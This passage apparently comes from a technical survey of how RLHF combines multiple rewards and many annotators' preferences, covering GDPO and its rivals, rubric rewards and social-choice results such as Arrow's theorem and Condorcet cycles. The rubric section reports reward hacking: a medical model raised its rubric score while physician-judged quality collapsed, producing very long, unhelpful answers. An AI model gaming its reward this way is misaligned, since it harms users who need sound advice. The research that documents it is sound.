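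Several research groups have since found weaknesses in GDPO. Bai, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization* that a single answer can dominate a group. If one answer in eight passes a test, it gets an advantage of 2.47 and each of the others gets −0.35. GDPO also counts overlapping rewards twice. If two rewards both favour short answers, adding them gives brevity unintended extra weight. Their method compresses large gaps between scores, then removes the correlations between rewards before adding them.

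*SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem that appears once a model has nearly mastered an objective. The remaining differences in that score are mostly noise, but GDPO scales them to the same size as the differences in every other reward. In one example, deviations of 0.05 grow to 1.41, while a real improvement on another objective counts for 1.73. The answer with the real improvement then ranks below one that benefited only from noise. The paper proposes giving more weight to rewards whose standard deviation is large relative to their mean.

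*CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) keeps the original weighted sum and changes only what the algorithm divides it by. The variance of a sum includes the variances of its parts, so a reward with a wide range can determine the size of the advantages almost alone. In the paper's example, one of three rewards accounts for 91% of the total. CorrGRPO replaces the covariances in this calculation with correlations, which don't depend on scale.

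Comparisons by these groups suggest that GDPO's benefit over GRPO is usually small and not reliable:

| Task and model size | Researchers | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calling, 1.5B | Liu and colleagues | 30.2% | 32.8% |
| Tool calling, 3B | Liu and colleagues | 39.2% | 40.9% |
| Tool calling, 1.5B | He and colleagues | 32.6% | 33.8% |
| Tool calling, 3B | He and colleagues | 36.3% | 35.6% |
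| Coding, 0.5B | Hu and colleagues | 26.0% | 26.0% |
| Coding, 1.5B | Hu and colleagues | 35.6% | 35.4% |
| Coding, 3B | Hu and colleagues | 43.3% | 43.4% |
| Coding, 7B | Hu and colleagues | 47.3% | 48.9% |

Each group found that its own method beat GDPO on average, just as the GDPO paper found that GDPO beat GRPO. The models were small and most gains were a few points, so it is too early to say which method is best.

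### When one objective improves at another's expense

Normalisation doesn't stop a model from pursuing whichever objective is easiest. Liu and colleagues trained models to solve mathematics problems correctly in at most 4,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Under both GRPO and GDPO, a 1.5-billion-parameter model learned to keep its answers short within about 100 training steps, and its accuracy fell at first. With a 7-billion-parameter model, cutting the weight on length to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often answers to AIME competition problems exceeded the limit, while cutting it to 0.25 had a clear effect.

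Making the easy reward conditional on the hard one worked better. When an answer could earn the length reward only if it was also correct, training with GDPO raised the model's accuracy on AIME from 55.4% to 57.7%. Without that condition, training lowered accuracy to 53.1%. The share of answers over the length limit fell from 85.6% before training to 12.3% with the condition and 0.2% without it.

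Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, explain how an objective can get worse even though it has a positive weight. For a small training step of size η, the average score on objective m changes by approximately

η · Cov(rₘ, R)

The covariance, Cov, is positive if answers with a higher total reward also tend to score higher on objective m. For a weighted sum, it equals

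Cov(rₘ, R) = Σ wⱼ · Cov(rₘ, rⱼ)

Suppose accuracy and brevity both have a weight of 1. If the variance of accuracy is 0.04 and its covariance with brevity is −0.06, its covariance with the combined reward is 0.04 − 0.06 = −0.02. The next training step will lower accuracy, because the answers with the highest combined reward are short and often wrong.

The researchers tested nine existing methods of scalarisation, including adjustable penalties like the one in Safe RLHF, and added one of their own. They trained three small models with each method to give accurate, clear and concise answers to mathematics problems. In 19 of the 30 runs, 18 of which used the two Qwen2.5 models, accuracy fell substantially from its peak while another objective improved. The newer Qwen3 model improved on all three objectives with most methods, so the choice of model mattered more than the choice of method.

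To check whether the other objectives caused the decline, Lu and Jiang trained one of the Qwen2.5 models on accuracy alone. It finished at 53.5%, compared with 35.9% when trained on an equally weighted sum of all three objectives. The result was more extreme in a summarisation task, where summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about four. They became more faithful to the source because they contained little that could be wrong, but they covered almost none of it.

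Their own method raises an objective's weight whenever its covariance with the training signal falls below a target. With the highest target they tried, final accuracy on the mathematics problems rose from 35.8% to 43.5%, though conciseness fell somewhat. The method didn't prevent the collapse in summarisation. The covariance rule predicts only the next small step, and in that task it had shown almost no sign of the collapse beforehand.

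### Rubrics and their essential criteria

For open-ended questions, developers increasingly use a rubric written for the particular prompt. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, compare two ways of turning it into a reward. In explicit aggregation, an AI judge checks each criterion separately, and the reward is

R = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

where cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't. Essential criteria had a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Criteria about avoiding common mistakes had a weight of 0.9. In implicit aggregation, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives the answer one overall score from 1 to 10.

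Models trained on a judge's overall score did best across medicine and science. Gunjal and colleagues found that fixed weights are easier to interpret but "can be brittle". With an overall score, the judge makes the trade-offs, so a developer can't see how much weight each objective got.

The weighted sum has the same weakness for rubrics as for other objectives. Suppose the rubric for the medicines question has one essential criterion with a weight of 1.0, telling people on other medication to ask a pharmacist, and four optional criteria with a total weight of 1.2, on matters such as storage and brand names. An answer that meets only the essential criterion scores 1.0 / 2.2 = 45%, while one that meets only the four optional criteria scores 1.2 / 2.2 = 55%.

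Giving an essential criterion enough weight prevents optional criteria from outweighing it. In the coding reward that Hu and colleagues use, a program that passes every test scores at least 0.95, and a program that fails even one scores at most 0.70, however closely it resembles the reference solution. This works because the list of rewards is short. In a long rubric, the essential criterion would need more weight than all the optional ones together.

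*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) shows what can happen when training exploits the weakness. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions, using a weighted sum of criteria as the reward. On new questions, its score on detailed rubrics of the same kind rose from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score on separate criteria, which physicians wrote to check whether an answer made the right decision for the user, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The trained model answered the message "My baby has a fever" with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, one of which was not to bury the referral in a long text.

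The incentive was visible before training. Adding the name of a relevant medical item to an answer, without any analysis, raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. Length alone didn't explain the damage, since shortening the trained model's answers by 42% left the physicians' score unchanged.

Their remedy, ProRubric, divides the criteria into two to five groups and gives credit for a group only if the answer meets every criterion in it:

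R = Σ Wₖsₖ / Σ Wₖ

Here Wₖ is the combined weight of the criteria in group k, and sₖ is 1 if they all hold and 0 otherwise. Each group also has a failure clause, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels its credit.

Giving credit only when a model meets every criterion in a group changes which improvements raise the reward most. Suppose a model meets three criteria in a group with independent probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2. Raising the 0.2 by 0.1 adds 8.1 percentage points to the chance of credit, while raising one of the others by 0.1 adds only 1.8. A weighted sum with equal weights would reward both changes equally. The drawback of grouping is that partial progress earns no credit, so a model that almost never completes a group gets little guidance from it.

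ProRubric raised the score on the physicians' criteria to 36.8, still far below the untrained model's 54.1, without lowering the score on the detailed rubrics, which reached 35.0. Grouping the original criteria without rewriting them recovered about a third of the loss. Scoring the whole list at once recovered nearly 40%, which fits the earlier result in favour of overall scores. Training the model to imitate good answers from the same dataset, without reinforcement learning, raised its score on the physicians' criteria above its starting point.

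Gating is a stricter remedy: failing an essential criterion cancels the whole reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies it to questions about images. The reward is zero if an answer scores below 0.5 on any essential criterion, or between 0.5 and 1 on at least two of them. The full method raised the average score on 15 tests by 4.7 points over the original model. The method also changed how the judge checked criteria, so the gain can't be credited to gating alone.

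Criteria with equal weights can have unequal influence if their scores vary by different amounts. When a score measures how closely a text matches a reference, an answer with one mistake and an answer with ten may both get more than 0.9. If such scores range from 0.90 to 0.99 while another criterion ranges from 0 to 1, the other criterion has about 11 times as much influence on the ranking. Yu and colleagues therefore stretch the scores within each group of answers. If all the scores in a group are above the threshold, the lowest becomes 0.5 and the highest becomes 1.

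When stretching is combined with gating, an answer that scores 0.97 on two essential criteria loses its entire reward if other answers in the group score 0.99 on both, because its stretched scores fall below 1.

Better aggregation may add little when the criteria already measure what matters. On two science tests, Qwen3-4B scored slightly higher after training with the weighted sum (44.7 and 62.9) than with ProRubric (43.9 and 61.1). *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also reports that an earlier group saw the same reversal between scores and blamed vague rubrics. Results from Gunjal and colleagues suggest that the criteria themselves matter. With the same scoring method, a model trained on AI-written medical rubrics scored 32.0% when the rubric writer had no reference answers and 35.9% when it had them. Rubrics by human experts gave 34.8%.

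### What developers report combining

Some developers publish the mixture of rewards they use. Ye and colleagues at Apple trained image-captioning models with three rewards: the share of a caption's claims that are correct and refer to something visible, the share of a reference caption's content that the caption covers, and the quality of its language. They normalise each reward as in GDPO, then take a weighted sum. A caption loses the language reward if it is much shorter or longer than the reference.

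The results of an earlier method, CapRL, gave a practical reason to balance these objectives. CapRL added 12.6 points to a 3-billion-parameter model's score on a test of how useful captions are for answering questions, but took 16.6 points off its score in direct comparisons of captions. The balanced reward added only 5.0 points to the usefulness score, but added 30.2 to the score in direct comparisons.

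The Chinese company Meituan gives a fuller account for its language model LongCat-Flash. Bai and colleagues list the rewards for each type of task:

| Task | Rewards combined |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | Correct answer, length |
| Coding | Working program, length |
| Following instructions | Automatic checks of explicit instructions, rubric |
| General writing | Rubric, reward model, length |

The rubric reward is a weighted average, but failing any essential criterion sets it to zero. The reward model judges general qualities such as fluency and completeness. If the rubric reward is below 0.5, the reward model's score can't exceed it, so polished writing can't make up for missing the main requirements. A similar rule reduces the length reward when an answer fails its main task.

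After training with this mixture, LongCat-Flash scored 89.0% on a test of creative writing, compared with 82.5% after training with GRPO and 70.6% before either kind of training. But its score on one coding test fell from 92.7% to 91.5%. In an earlier trial on a smaller model, the same method had lowered the creative writing score from 30.1% to 21.5%.

The company rescales the rewards, removes their correlations, and then adds them with equal weight. For writing that passes its rubric, being short enough therefore counts as much as the reward model's quality score.

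## When people disagree, whose preferences does a single reward favour?

Users still disagree about which answer is better even after a developer has decided how much accuracy, safety and brevity should count. A single reward has to rank the answers despite this disagreement. In the ideal case it ranks them by Borda score, which favours broadly acceptable answers. Changes to the data or the training procedure can instead make it favour a bare majority, whoever happened to label a pair, or annotators who misreport what they want.

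### How far individuals differ from the average

On Chatbot Arena, users enter a prompt, see answers from two unnamed language models and vote for the better one. The site combines everyone's votes into one ranking of the models. Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026), in *Personalized Benchmarking*, calculated a separate ranking for each of 115 active users and measured its correlation with the overall ranking, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The correlations averaged 0.04 with the Bradley–Terry model and 0.43 with Elo, the rating system used in chess.

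Both methods used the same votes and the same S-shaped curve. Bradley–Terry fits all of a user's votes at once, so a model that won its only two contests can get an extremely high score. Elo starts every model at the same rating and moves it by at most 32 points per vote, so models with few votes stay near the middle. Gârbacea and colleagues think that Bradley–Terry captures individual preferences that Elo smooths away. But the Bradley–Terry correlation of 0.04 probably reflects unstable estimates as well as different tastes, because Elo would be very unlikely to produce a correlation of 0.43 if users' votes had no relation to the overall ranking.

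The data for each user are sparse. The average user entered 59 different prompts, and there were 20 models, so each model took part in about six of that user's contests. Suppose a user would favour one model in 60% of its contests and another in 40%. After six contests each, the favoured model ties with or trails the other about a third of the time. This noise lowers both correlations. A fairer test would split each user's votes in half and measure how closely the two resulting rankings agree.

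Some of the differences are probably real. A predictor given only a user's topics and writing style predicted that user's Elo ratings with 35% less error than the average ratings did, but the test covered just 18 users, and the researchers had used the same 18 to choose the predictor's design. Differences linked to topics may also reflect context. Someone who asks for code and someone who asks for stories could rank the models differently without disagreeing about any answer.

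### What no ranking rule can do

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that every way of combining rankings has a serious drawback. His theorem concerns rules that turn each person's ranking of three or more options into one ranking for the group. No such rule meets all four of these conditions:

- Unrestricted preferences: the rule works whatever rankings people have.
- Unanimity: if everyone prefers A to B, the group ranking puts A above B.
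- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group's order of A and B depends only on how each person orders A and B.
- No dictator: there is no person whose ranking always decides the group's.

*AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) applies the theorem to the people whose feedback trains a language model. Where reward learning follows the Borda score, it gives up independence. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) illustrates this with five people who rank three colours:

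| | Two people | Three people |
|---|---|---|
| First | Red | Blue |
| Second | Green | Red |
| Third | Blue | Green |

A colour gets one Borda point each time a person ranks it above another colour. Red gets 7 points, blue 6 and green 2, so red comes first. Without green, blue would beat red by three votes to two. All five people prefer red to green, but only three prefer blue to green, so including green helps red.

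Arrow's theorem covers only rules that use rankings. Expected utility avoids it by using strength of preference, which ordinary comparisons don't record. Stanford's textbook chapter *Aggregation* discusses avoiding it by restricting the preferences people can have. Suppose answers differ only in length, and everyone has an ideal length and likes an answer less the further it is from that ideal. With an odd number of people, majority votes then always give a consistent ranking. Real answers differ in more than one respect, so developers can't rely on this.

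*AI Alignment and Social Choice* also covers a theorem by Amartya Sen about individual rights. Suppose a couple shares an assistant that can tell crude jokes to Ann, to Bob or to nobody. Ann most wants nobody to hear them, but would rather hear them herself than have Bob hear them. Bob most wants Ann to hear them, but would rather hear them himself than have nobody hear them. If each has the right to decide whether they hear the jokes themselves, Ann's choice ranks "nobody" above "Ann", and Bob's ranks "Bob" above "nobody". But both prefer "Ann" to "Bob", so no ranking can respect both their rights and their shared preference. Sen proved that a rule that works for all preferences and respects unanimity can guarantee such a right to at most one person.

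### The compromise or the majority's favourite

Three people rank blue first, two rank it last, and nobody ranks red last. Halpern and colleagues describe red's win as typical of Borda, which selects a compromise over an answer with a narrow majority behind it. *Jackpot!* calls the result counterintuitive because most people prefer blue. Someone could defend it on the grounds that a shared chatbot should avoid answers that many users rank last. The rankings alone can't settle whether red should win, because they don't show how strongly the two people who rank blue last dislike it.

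Copeland's rule, which counts the majority contests each option wins, puts blue first. Blue beats both other colours, red beats only green, and green beats neither. An option that beats every other by majority, as blue does, is called a Condorcet winner. Copeland's rule always puts a Condorcet winner first, but Borda sometimes doesn't.

Training on only the majority verdict for each pair changes the rule from Borda to Copeland. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, recommend this because it guarantees that a Condorcet winner gets the highest reward. However, it can leave the minority with almost no influence on the policy. Suppose 51% of annotators prefer A to B, and the policy starts out writing both equally often and is trained with β = 1. If the reward model learns from every judgement, the fitted reward gap is only 0.04, and the policy writes A 51% of the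 time. If the reward model learns only that A won, nothing in the data limits the gap, and the policy can end up almost never writing B. Xiao and colleagues also raise this as a question of fairness. When three people prefer one answer and two prefer another, they consider it more balanced to give the first answer 60% of the time than always.

### Near-duplicate answers

Language models often write the same answer in many slightly different ways, so datasets can easily contain the near-copies that change a Borda ranking. In the colour example, red has a higher Borda score than blue only if green makes up more than a fifth of the options drawn for comparison. With one of each colour, green makes up a third. If three shades of blue are added that people like exactly as much as the original, green falls to a sixth and blue overtakes red, although nobody's preferences have changed.

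Adding copies of an option can hurt it. Three extra shades of red would also reduce green to a sixth, which would put blue ahead of red. Extra shades of green would help red.

Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers that resemble many others. They represent each answer as a point in space, with similar answers close together. An answer's weight is the share of the space that lies closer to it than to any other answer, and each comparison counts in proportion to the product of its two answers' weights. If red, green and the group of blues each cover a third of the space, the four blues share a weight of one third, and red is back in first place.

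The result depends on how the developer measures similarity. The proof assumes that people's preferences change only gradually as answers become less similar, but an answer that gives a medicine dose of 500 mg may be measured as very similar to one that gives 5,000 mg, even though the second is dangerous. The remedy stops the number of copies from determining whether red or blue wins, but it doesn't show which should win.

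### Annotators who misreport

The three people who prefer blue could make it win under Borda by lying. If two of them claim to prefer green to red, red falls to 5 points, green rises to 4, and blue wins with 6. Their honest rankings put red second, which gave red enough points to beat blue.

A training method is strategyproof if no annotator can get a policy they like better by misreporting their preferences. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that two methods designed for annotators with diverse preferences lack this property. With one of them, a single dishonest annotator can make the policy almost arbitrarily bad for the group. The annotator gains influence over the features of the answers that matter by claiming a strong preference about a feature that nobody cares about.

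Completely preventing people from gaining by misreporting their preferences can greatly reduce average welfare. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that a voting rule that does this, called strategyproof, must either always follow one fixed voter or only choose between two fixed options. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that a strategyproof training method has the same limits. With k annotators, the average welfare it achieves can be as low as 1/k of the best achievable, or one fortieth for a team of 40 contractors like OpenAI's.

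They therefore propose a method that is only approximately strategyproof. It fits a separate reward to each annotator, takes the median of each parameter across annotators, and then chooses a policy cautiously to allow for estimation error. Suppose five annotators place weights of −2, 0, 1, 3 and 4 on brevity. The mean is 1.2 and the median is 1. If the last annotator reports 40 instead of 4, the mean rises to 8.4 but the median stays at 1. Under further assumptions, including that a policy can adjust each feature independently, the gain from lying shrinks as each annotator judges more pairs.

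The median limits the effect of exaggeration because it doesn't depend on how strong the extreme preferences are, but this means it also disregards the strength of sincere ones. In the Pell Grant example, the information was worth −1 to 80% of students and +10 to the rest, so the median is −1 even though the average is +1.2.

These results describe the worst case. A contractor who labels answers for an hourly wage has little to gain from steering the model. The incentive is probably greater on a public website, where people who care about the result can vote as often as they like.

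### When the reward overrules everyone

*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) proved that a trained reward model can rank two answers in the opposite order to every annotator. This can happen because the model uses one formula for all answers, so raising one answer's reward changes others. In an election, each candidate has a separate score, and Borda, Copeland and every other standard voting rule respect unanimity.

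Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, give an example with a single annotator. Two numbers describe each answer. A is (1, 0), B is (0, 0) and C is (−0.1, 0.1). The annotator values an answer at half its first number plus its second. This makes A worth 0.5, C worth 0.05 and B worth 0, so the annotator prefers A to C and C to B.

The reward model uses a formula of the same kind,

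r = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂, with θ₁² + θ₂² = 1

where x₁ and x₂ are the answer's two numbers, and training chooses θ₁ and θ₂. The condition on the right fixes the length of the vector (θ₁, θ₂), so training can change only its direction. The following table compares the annotator's own direction with the one that minimises the logistic loss, added up over the three pairs:

| (θ₁, θ₂) | Reward of A | Reward of B | Reward of C | Loss |
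|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.447, 0.894), the annotator's direction | 0.45 | 0 | 0.04 | 1.68 |
| (0.998, 0.055), the lowest loss | 1.00 | 0 | −0.09 | 1.34 |

The trained model ranks B above C, although the only annotator prefers C. B and C are so similar that changing the direction can reduce the loss on that pair by at most 0.14. It can reduce the loss by 1 or more on each pair that includes A. Training therefore widens A's lead and puts B and C in the wrong order.

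If the vector could be any length, the model could fit all three comparisons almost perfectly by multiplying the annotator's own weights by a large number. With several annotators, disagreement prevents this. If some prefer A to B and others prefer B to A, a large gap between the rewards for A and B produces a large loss on one group's choices. According to Hollender and Kraiczy, this limits the rewards in much the same way as a fixed length does.

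A more flexible formula doesn't remove the problem entirely. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that unanimity can still fail for polynomials of any fixed degree, and for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, if their parameters are bounded. However, their counterexamples for polynomials need more answers as the degree rises, from 8 for degree 2 to 112 for degree 10. The proofs don't show how often unanimity fails in large reward models.

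Perfect agreement among many annotators is rare. Hollender and Kraiczy consider the result more relevant when the "voters" are a few written principles. An answer that is more helpful, more honest and less harmful than another should get the higher reward, but a model trained on comparisons under each principle might not score it higher.

Researchers have proposed three remedies:

- *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* replaces the loss with a version of Copeland's rule. It fills the ranking from the top in Copeland order and accepts an answer only if a linear formula can place it there without violating unanimity. This works if a linear formula can represent every annotator's own ranking.
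- Hollender and Kraiczy change the data instead. A linear reward respects unanimity, under some further assumptions, if the differences between compared answers are equally large and point equally often in every direction. It can still contradict a majority.
- Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, add a correction to each answer's reward and keep the total correction as small as possible. New answers have no correction, so they also train the linear part to make fewer mistakes without it. On a dataset of real annotators, it violated 16% fewer unanimous and majority preferences than a linear Bradley–Terry model.

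### How much welfare can be lost

Even a rule with none of these faults can't always find the answer with the highest average value, because comparisons contain too little information about how strongly people prefer one answer to another. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how large the loss can be. They define a method's distortion as the worst case, over all populations, of the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method delivers. A distortion of 1 means the method always achieves the best average utility, while a distortion of 3 means it may deliver only a third of that.

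They assume that each person values every answer between 0 and 1 and chooses between answers according to

P(A over B) = σ(κ · (u(A) − u(B)))

where u is that person's utility and κ measures how reliably people choose the answer they value more. If each annotator judges one pair and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(κ / 2) · (1 + e^(−κ)) / (1 − e^(−κ))

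Reward learning without a KL penalty has a distortion of at most the square of this:

| κ | Chance of choosing an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Best possible guarantee | Upper bound for reward learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.0 | 25 |

For large κ, the distortion of reward learning is at least about κ, which is twice the best possible. Nash learning from human feedback, which trains on win rates without first turning them into a reward, achieves the best possible guarantee. The bounds get worse as people choose more reliably, because random errors carry information about how much people care. Someone who chooses A only 60% of the time probably cares little about the difference, but someone who always chooses A may care a little or a lot.

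A population like the one in their proof shows why some loss is unavoidable. Suppose 20% of people value answer A at 1 and all other answers at 0, while the other 80% value A at 0 and all other answers at 0.1. With κ = 5, the minority chooses A over another answer 99.3% of the time and the majority does so 37.8% of the time, so A is chosen 50% of the time overall. The other answers also split 50–50 against one another. The data therefore look as if everyone were indifferent, even though A has an average value of 0.20 and the others only 0.08. A method that uses these data can only guess, and if there are many answers it will almost certainly miss A and deliver an average value 2.5 times lower than it could have.

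The KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to its starting point, can make the loss much larger. Suppose most comparisons in the dataset involve a popular answer C, but the starting policy almost never writes C. The rewards of two other answers, A and B, then depend mainly on how often people prefer each to C. A tiny minority that loves B can make B win slightly more often against C than A does, although A is far better on average. The penalty keeps the policy from writing C, so it chooses B over A. Gölz and colleagues show that the distortion can then grow exponentially with κ.

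*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, traces this exponential loss to the mismatch between the answers in the dataset and the answers the starting policy generates. If the two have the same distribution and the rewards are bounded, reward learning's distortion is within a constant factor of the best possible. With a mismatch, the distortion is roughly proportional to κ times the logarithm of the largest ratio between an answer's frequencies in the two. If no answer is more than 100 times as common in one as in the other, that logarithm is at most 4.6. This is a good reason to have annotators compare answers from the model being trained instead of reusing comparisons of another model's answers.

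The bounds also apply to public leaderboards that use the Bradley–Terry model. Gölz and colleagues point out that, in the worst case, the top model on Chatbot Arena could be about κ times less useful to the average user than another model on the list. They also worry that the site shows new and highly ranked models more often, because distortion has no limit under some ways of choosing pairs.

### What a second judgement adds

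Suppose half of all annotators choose a long answer over a short one. The annotators may all be indifferent to length, or half may strongly prefer long answers and the other half short ones. One judgement from each person can't distinguish these cases. If each person also compares a long and a short answer to another question, indifferent people will choose the same length twice about half the time, while people with strong preferences will nearly always do so.

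How a reward combines people's utilities matters to a developer who wants to avoid answers that are bad for some users. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the other half. Both average 2, but Nash welfare, which multiplies people's utilities instead of adding them, is higher for the first answer (2 × 2 = 4) than for the second (3 × 1 = 3). One judgement per annotator isn't enough to tell which answer has higher Nash welfare. Two are enough if answers have known features and how much people value an answer depends on those features in a simple way.

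Those assumptions are needed. In the earlier population, where 20% of people love answer A, someone who compares A with two other answers gives A the same result both times in 62% of cases. For any other answer, two comparisons with rivals other than A agree only 50% of the time, so the second judgement shows that people are divided over A. But the figure would also be 62% if 20% of people hated A and the rest slightly preferred it, which would make A the worst answer on average. A third judgement would help to separate the two cases, because people who love A would choose it every time. A would win all three comparisons 24% of the time in the first population and 19% in the second.

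### Does one label per pair solve the problem?

Xiao and colleagues ask why RLHF works well in practice if it violates many principles of voting theory. They argue that developers usually collect only one judgement of each pair, so the dataset never records that people split 60–40 on a pair. They prove that if one answer wins all its recorded comparisons, it gets the highest reward.

The guarantee applies to the recorded judgements, not to the population's preferences. Suppose a different randomly chosen person judges each pair of colours in the earlier example. Blue has a 60% chance of beating red and a 60% chance of beating green, so it wins both comparisons only 36% of the time. Red wins both its comparisons 40% of the time. In the remaining 24%, the three judgements form a cycle. Blue, the majority's favourite, therefore comes first less often than red. If one person judges all three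 pairs, as OpenAI's contractors did when they ranked several answers to a prompt, the winner is that person's favourite.

Nasipuri and colleagues point out that the proof also assumes each answer can have its own reward. If 100 people each judge a different pair, all of them similar, and 60 prefer humour, a real reward model can't easily fit each choice separately, so it learns something close to a 60–40 split. This probably brings it back towards the Borda ranking, even when no pair is judged twice.

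There is a simpler explanation for the success of RLHF. Halpern and colleagues note that it has worked well on tasks where annotators mostly agree, and when people agree, all reasonable voting rules give much the same result. Xiao and colleagues accept that the benefit they describe is "largely incidental", because developers collect one judgement per pair to save money. They recommend training on the majority verdict if developers collect more than one.

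A few extra judgements don't make that verdict reliable when opinion is closely divided. With five separate annotators for each pair of colours, blue wins both of its majority votes only 47% of the time. With 25 per pair, it wins both 72% of the time.

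## What happens when preferences form a cycle?

Collecting more judgements makes each majority verdict more reliable, but the verdicts can still contradict one another. In a Condorcet cycle, majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, so no single reward can match all three preferences. A Bradley–Terry reward fitted to a perfectly balanced cycle gives the three answers equal scores. Some preference models can represent cycles, and some training methods can choose among the answers in a cycle. Whether they are worth using depends on how many cycles in real data reflect lasting preferences, and the evidence so far suggests that most are accidental.

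### How consistent judgements form a cycle

Suppose three people rank the short medicine answer, the long one and the referral to a pharmacist:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person in a hurry | Short | Long | Referral |
| Person who wants reasons | Long | Referral | Short |
| Cautious person | Referral | Short | Long |

Each person's ranking is consistent, but two of the three prefer the short answer to the long one, two prefer the long one to the referral, and two prefer the referral to the short one. The same cycle appears in any population that splits evenly between these rankings.

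One person can produce a cycle by comparing options on three criteria and choosing whichever wins on more of them. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) give an example from HELM, a public comparison of language models. On questions about formal logic, three models scored as follows:

| Criterion | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | GPT-4 (65%) | Qwen1.5 (49%) | GPT-3.5 (40%) |
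| Time | Qwen1.5 (0.32 s) | GPT-3.5 (0.41 s) | GPT-4 (0.49 s) |
| Length of output | GPT-3.5 (1.00 bytes) | GPT-4 (1.17 bytes) | Qwen1.5 (2.00 bytes) |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length, so counting the criteria each model wins produces a cycle. Counting ignores the size of each difference, so a lead of 16 points in accuracy counts the same as a saving of less than one byte. A weighted sum would account for these sizes and could not produce a cycle.

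Averaging each model's ranks also avoids cycles, but here it gives a three-way tie. It can also make the order of two models depend on a third. Gordienko and colleagues found that adding one model could reverse the order of two others in 44 of the 57 subjects they examined.

### The loop test

There is an exact test of whether a Bradley–Terry reward can fit a set of preferences. Let W(A, B) be the logarithm of the odds that people prefer A to B:

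W(A, B) = ln [P(A over B) / P(B over A)]

Under the Bradley–Terry model this equals r(A) − r(B). Around a loop of three answers, the rewards therefore cancel:

W(A, B) + W(B, C) + W(C, A) = r(A) − r(B) + r(B) − r(C) + r(C) − r(A) = 0

A reward can fit every pair exactly only if the log-odds around every loop sum to zero. If they do, a developer can give C a reward of 0 and every other answer its log-odds of being preferred to C, and these rewards will reproduce all the percentages. When the data cover every pair, checking loops of three answers is enough.

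*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) applies the test to a cycle like the one above, in which two thirds of people prefer each answer to the next. Each link has log-odds of ln 2, so the sum is 3 ln 2, or about 2.08, and no reward fits these preferences.

Training still produces a reward. Each answer wins two thirds of its comparisons with one rival and one third with the other, so all three have a Borda score of one half. Equal Borda scores mean equal rewards, by the equation that Halpern and colleagues trace to Zermelo. The reward model therefore predicts a 50–50 split for every pair, as it would if the annotators had chosen at random. Its average loss is 0.693, compared with 0.637 for a model that predicted the true two-thirds majorities. Equal rewards also leave the policy unchanged, so if it wrote the short answer 60% of the time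 before training, it still will afterwards.

In an uneven cycle, the rewards differ. Suppose 80% of people prefer the short answer to the long one, 60% prefer the long answer to the referral, and 55% prefer the referral to the short answer. If all pairs are equally common, the Borda scores are 62.5% for the short answer, 47.5% for the referral and 40% for the long answer. A reward that ranks them in this order contradicts two of the three majorities. Ranking the long answer second would contradict only the 55% majority.

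Preferences can fail the loop test without forming a cycle. In the earlier example, 80% preferred A to B, 80% preferred B to C and 75% preferred A to C. The loop sum is 1.39 + 1.39 − 1.10 = 1.67, but a reward can still rank A above B and B above C. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that when no pair is tied, a reward can agree with every majority if and only if there is no Condorcet cycle. It also shows that any cycle of more than three answers contains a cycle of three.

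### How likely cycles are in theory

If three people each pick one of the six possible rankings of three answers at random, 12 of the 216 combinations (5.6%) form a cycle. Liu and colleagues get about 6% by randomly drawing the share of a population that holds each ranking.

Their main result concerns longer lists of answers. With n answers and at least three annotators,

P(at least one cycle) ≥ 1 − c₁ · e^(−c₂n)

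where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. The probability approaches 1 as the number of answers grows. Dong and colleagues describe this as a result about a growing pool of annotators, but the theorem holds even for a panel of three.

If three annotators rank answers at random, a cycle becomes more likely as the number of answers grows. For example, 300 answers can be divided into 100 separate groups of three. Each group independently has a 5.6% chance of forming a cycle, so the chance that none does is 0.944 to the power of 100, or about 0.3%. For 30 answers, the same calculation gives a 43% chance of at least one cycle. The true chance is higher because the calculation leaves out cycles among answers from different groups.

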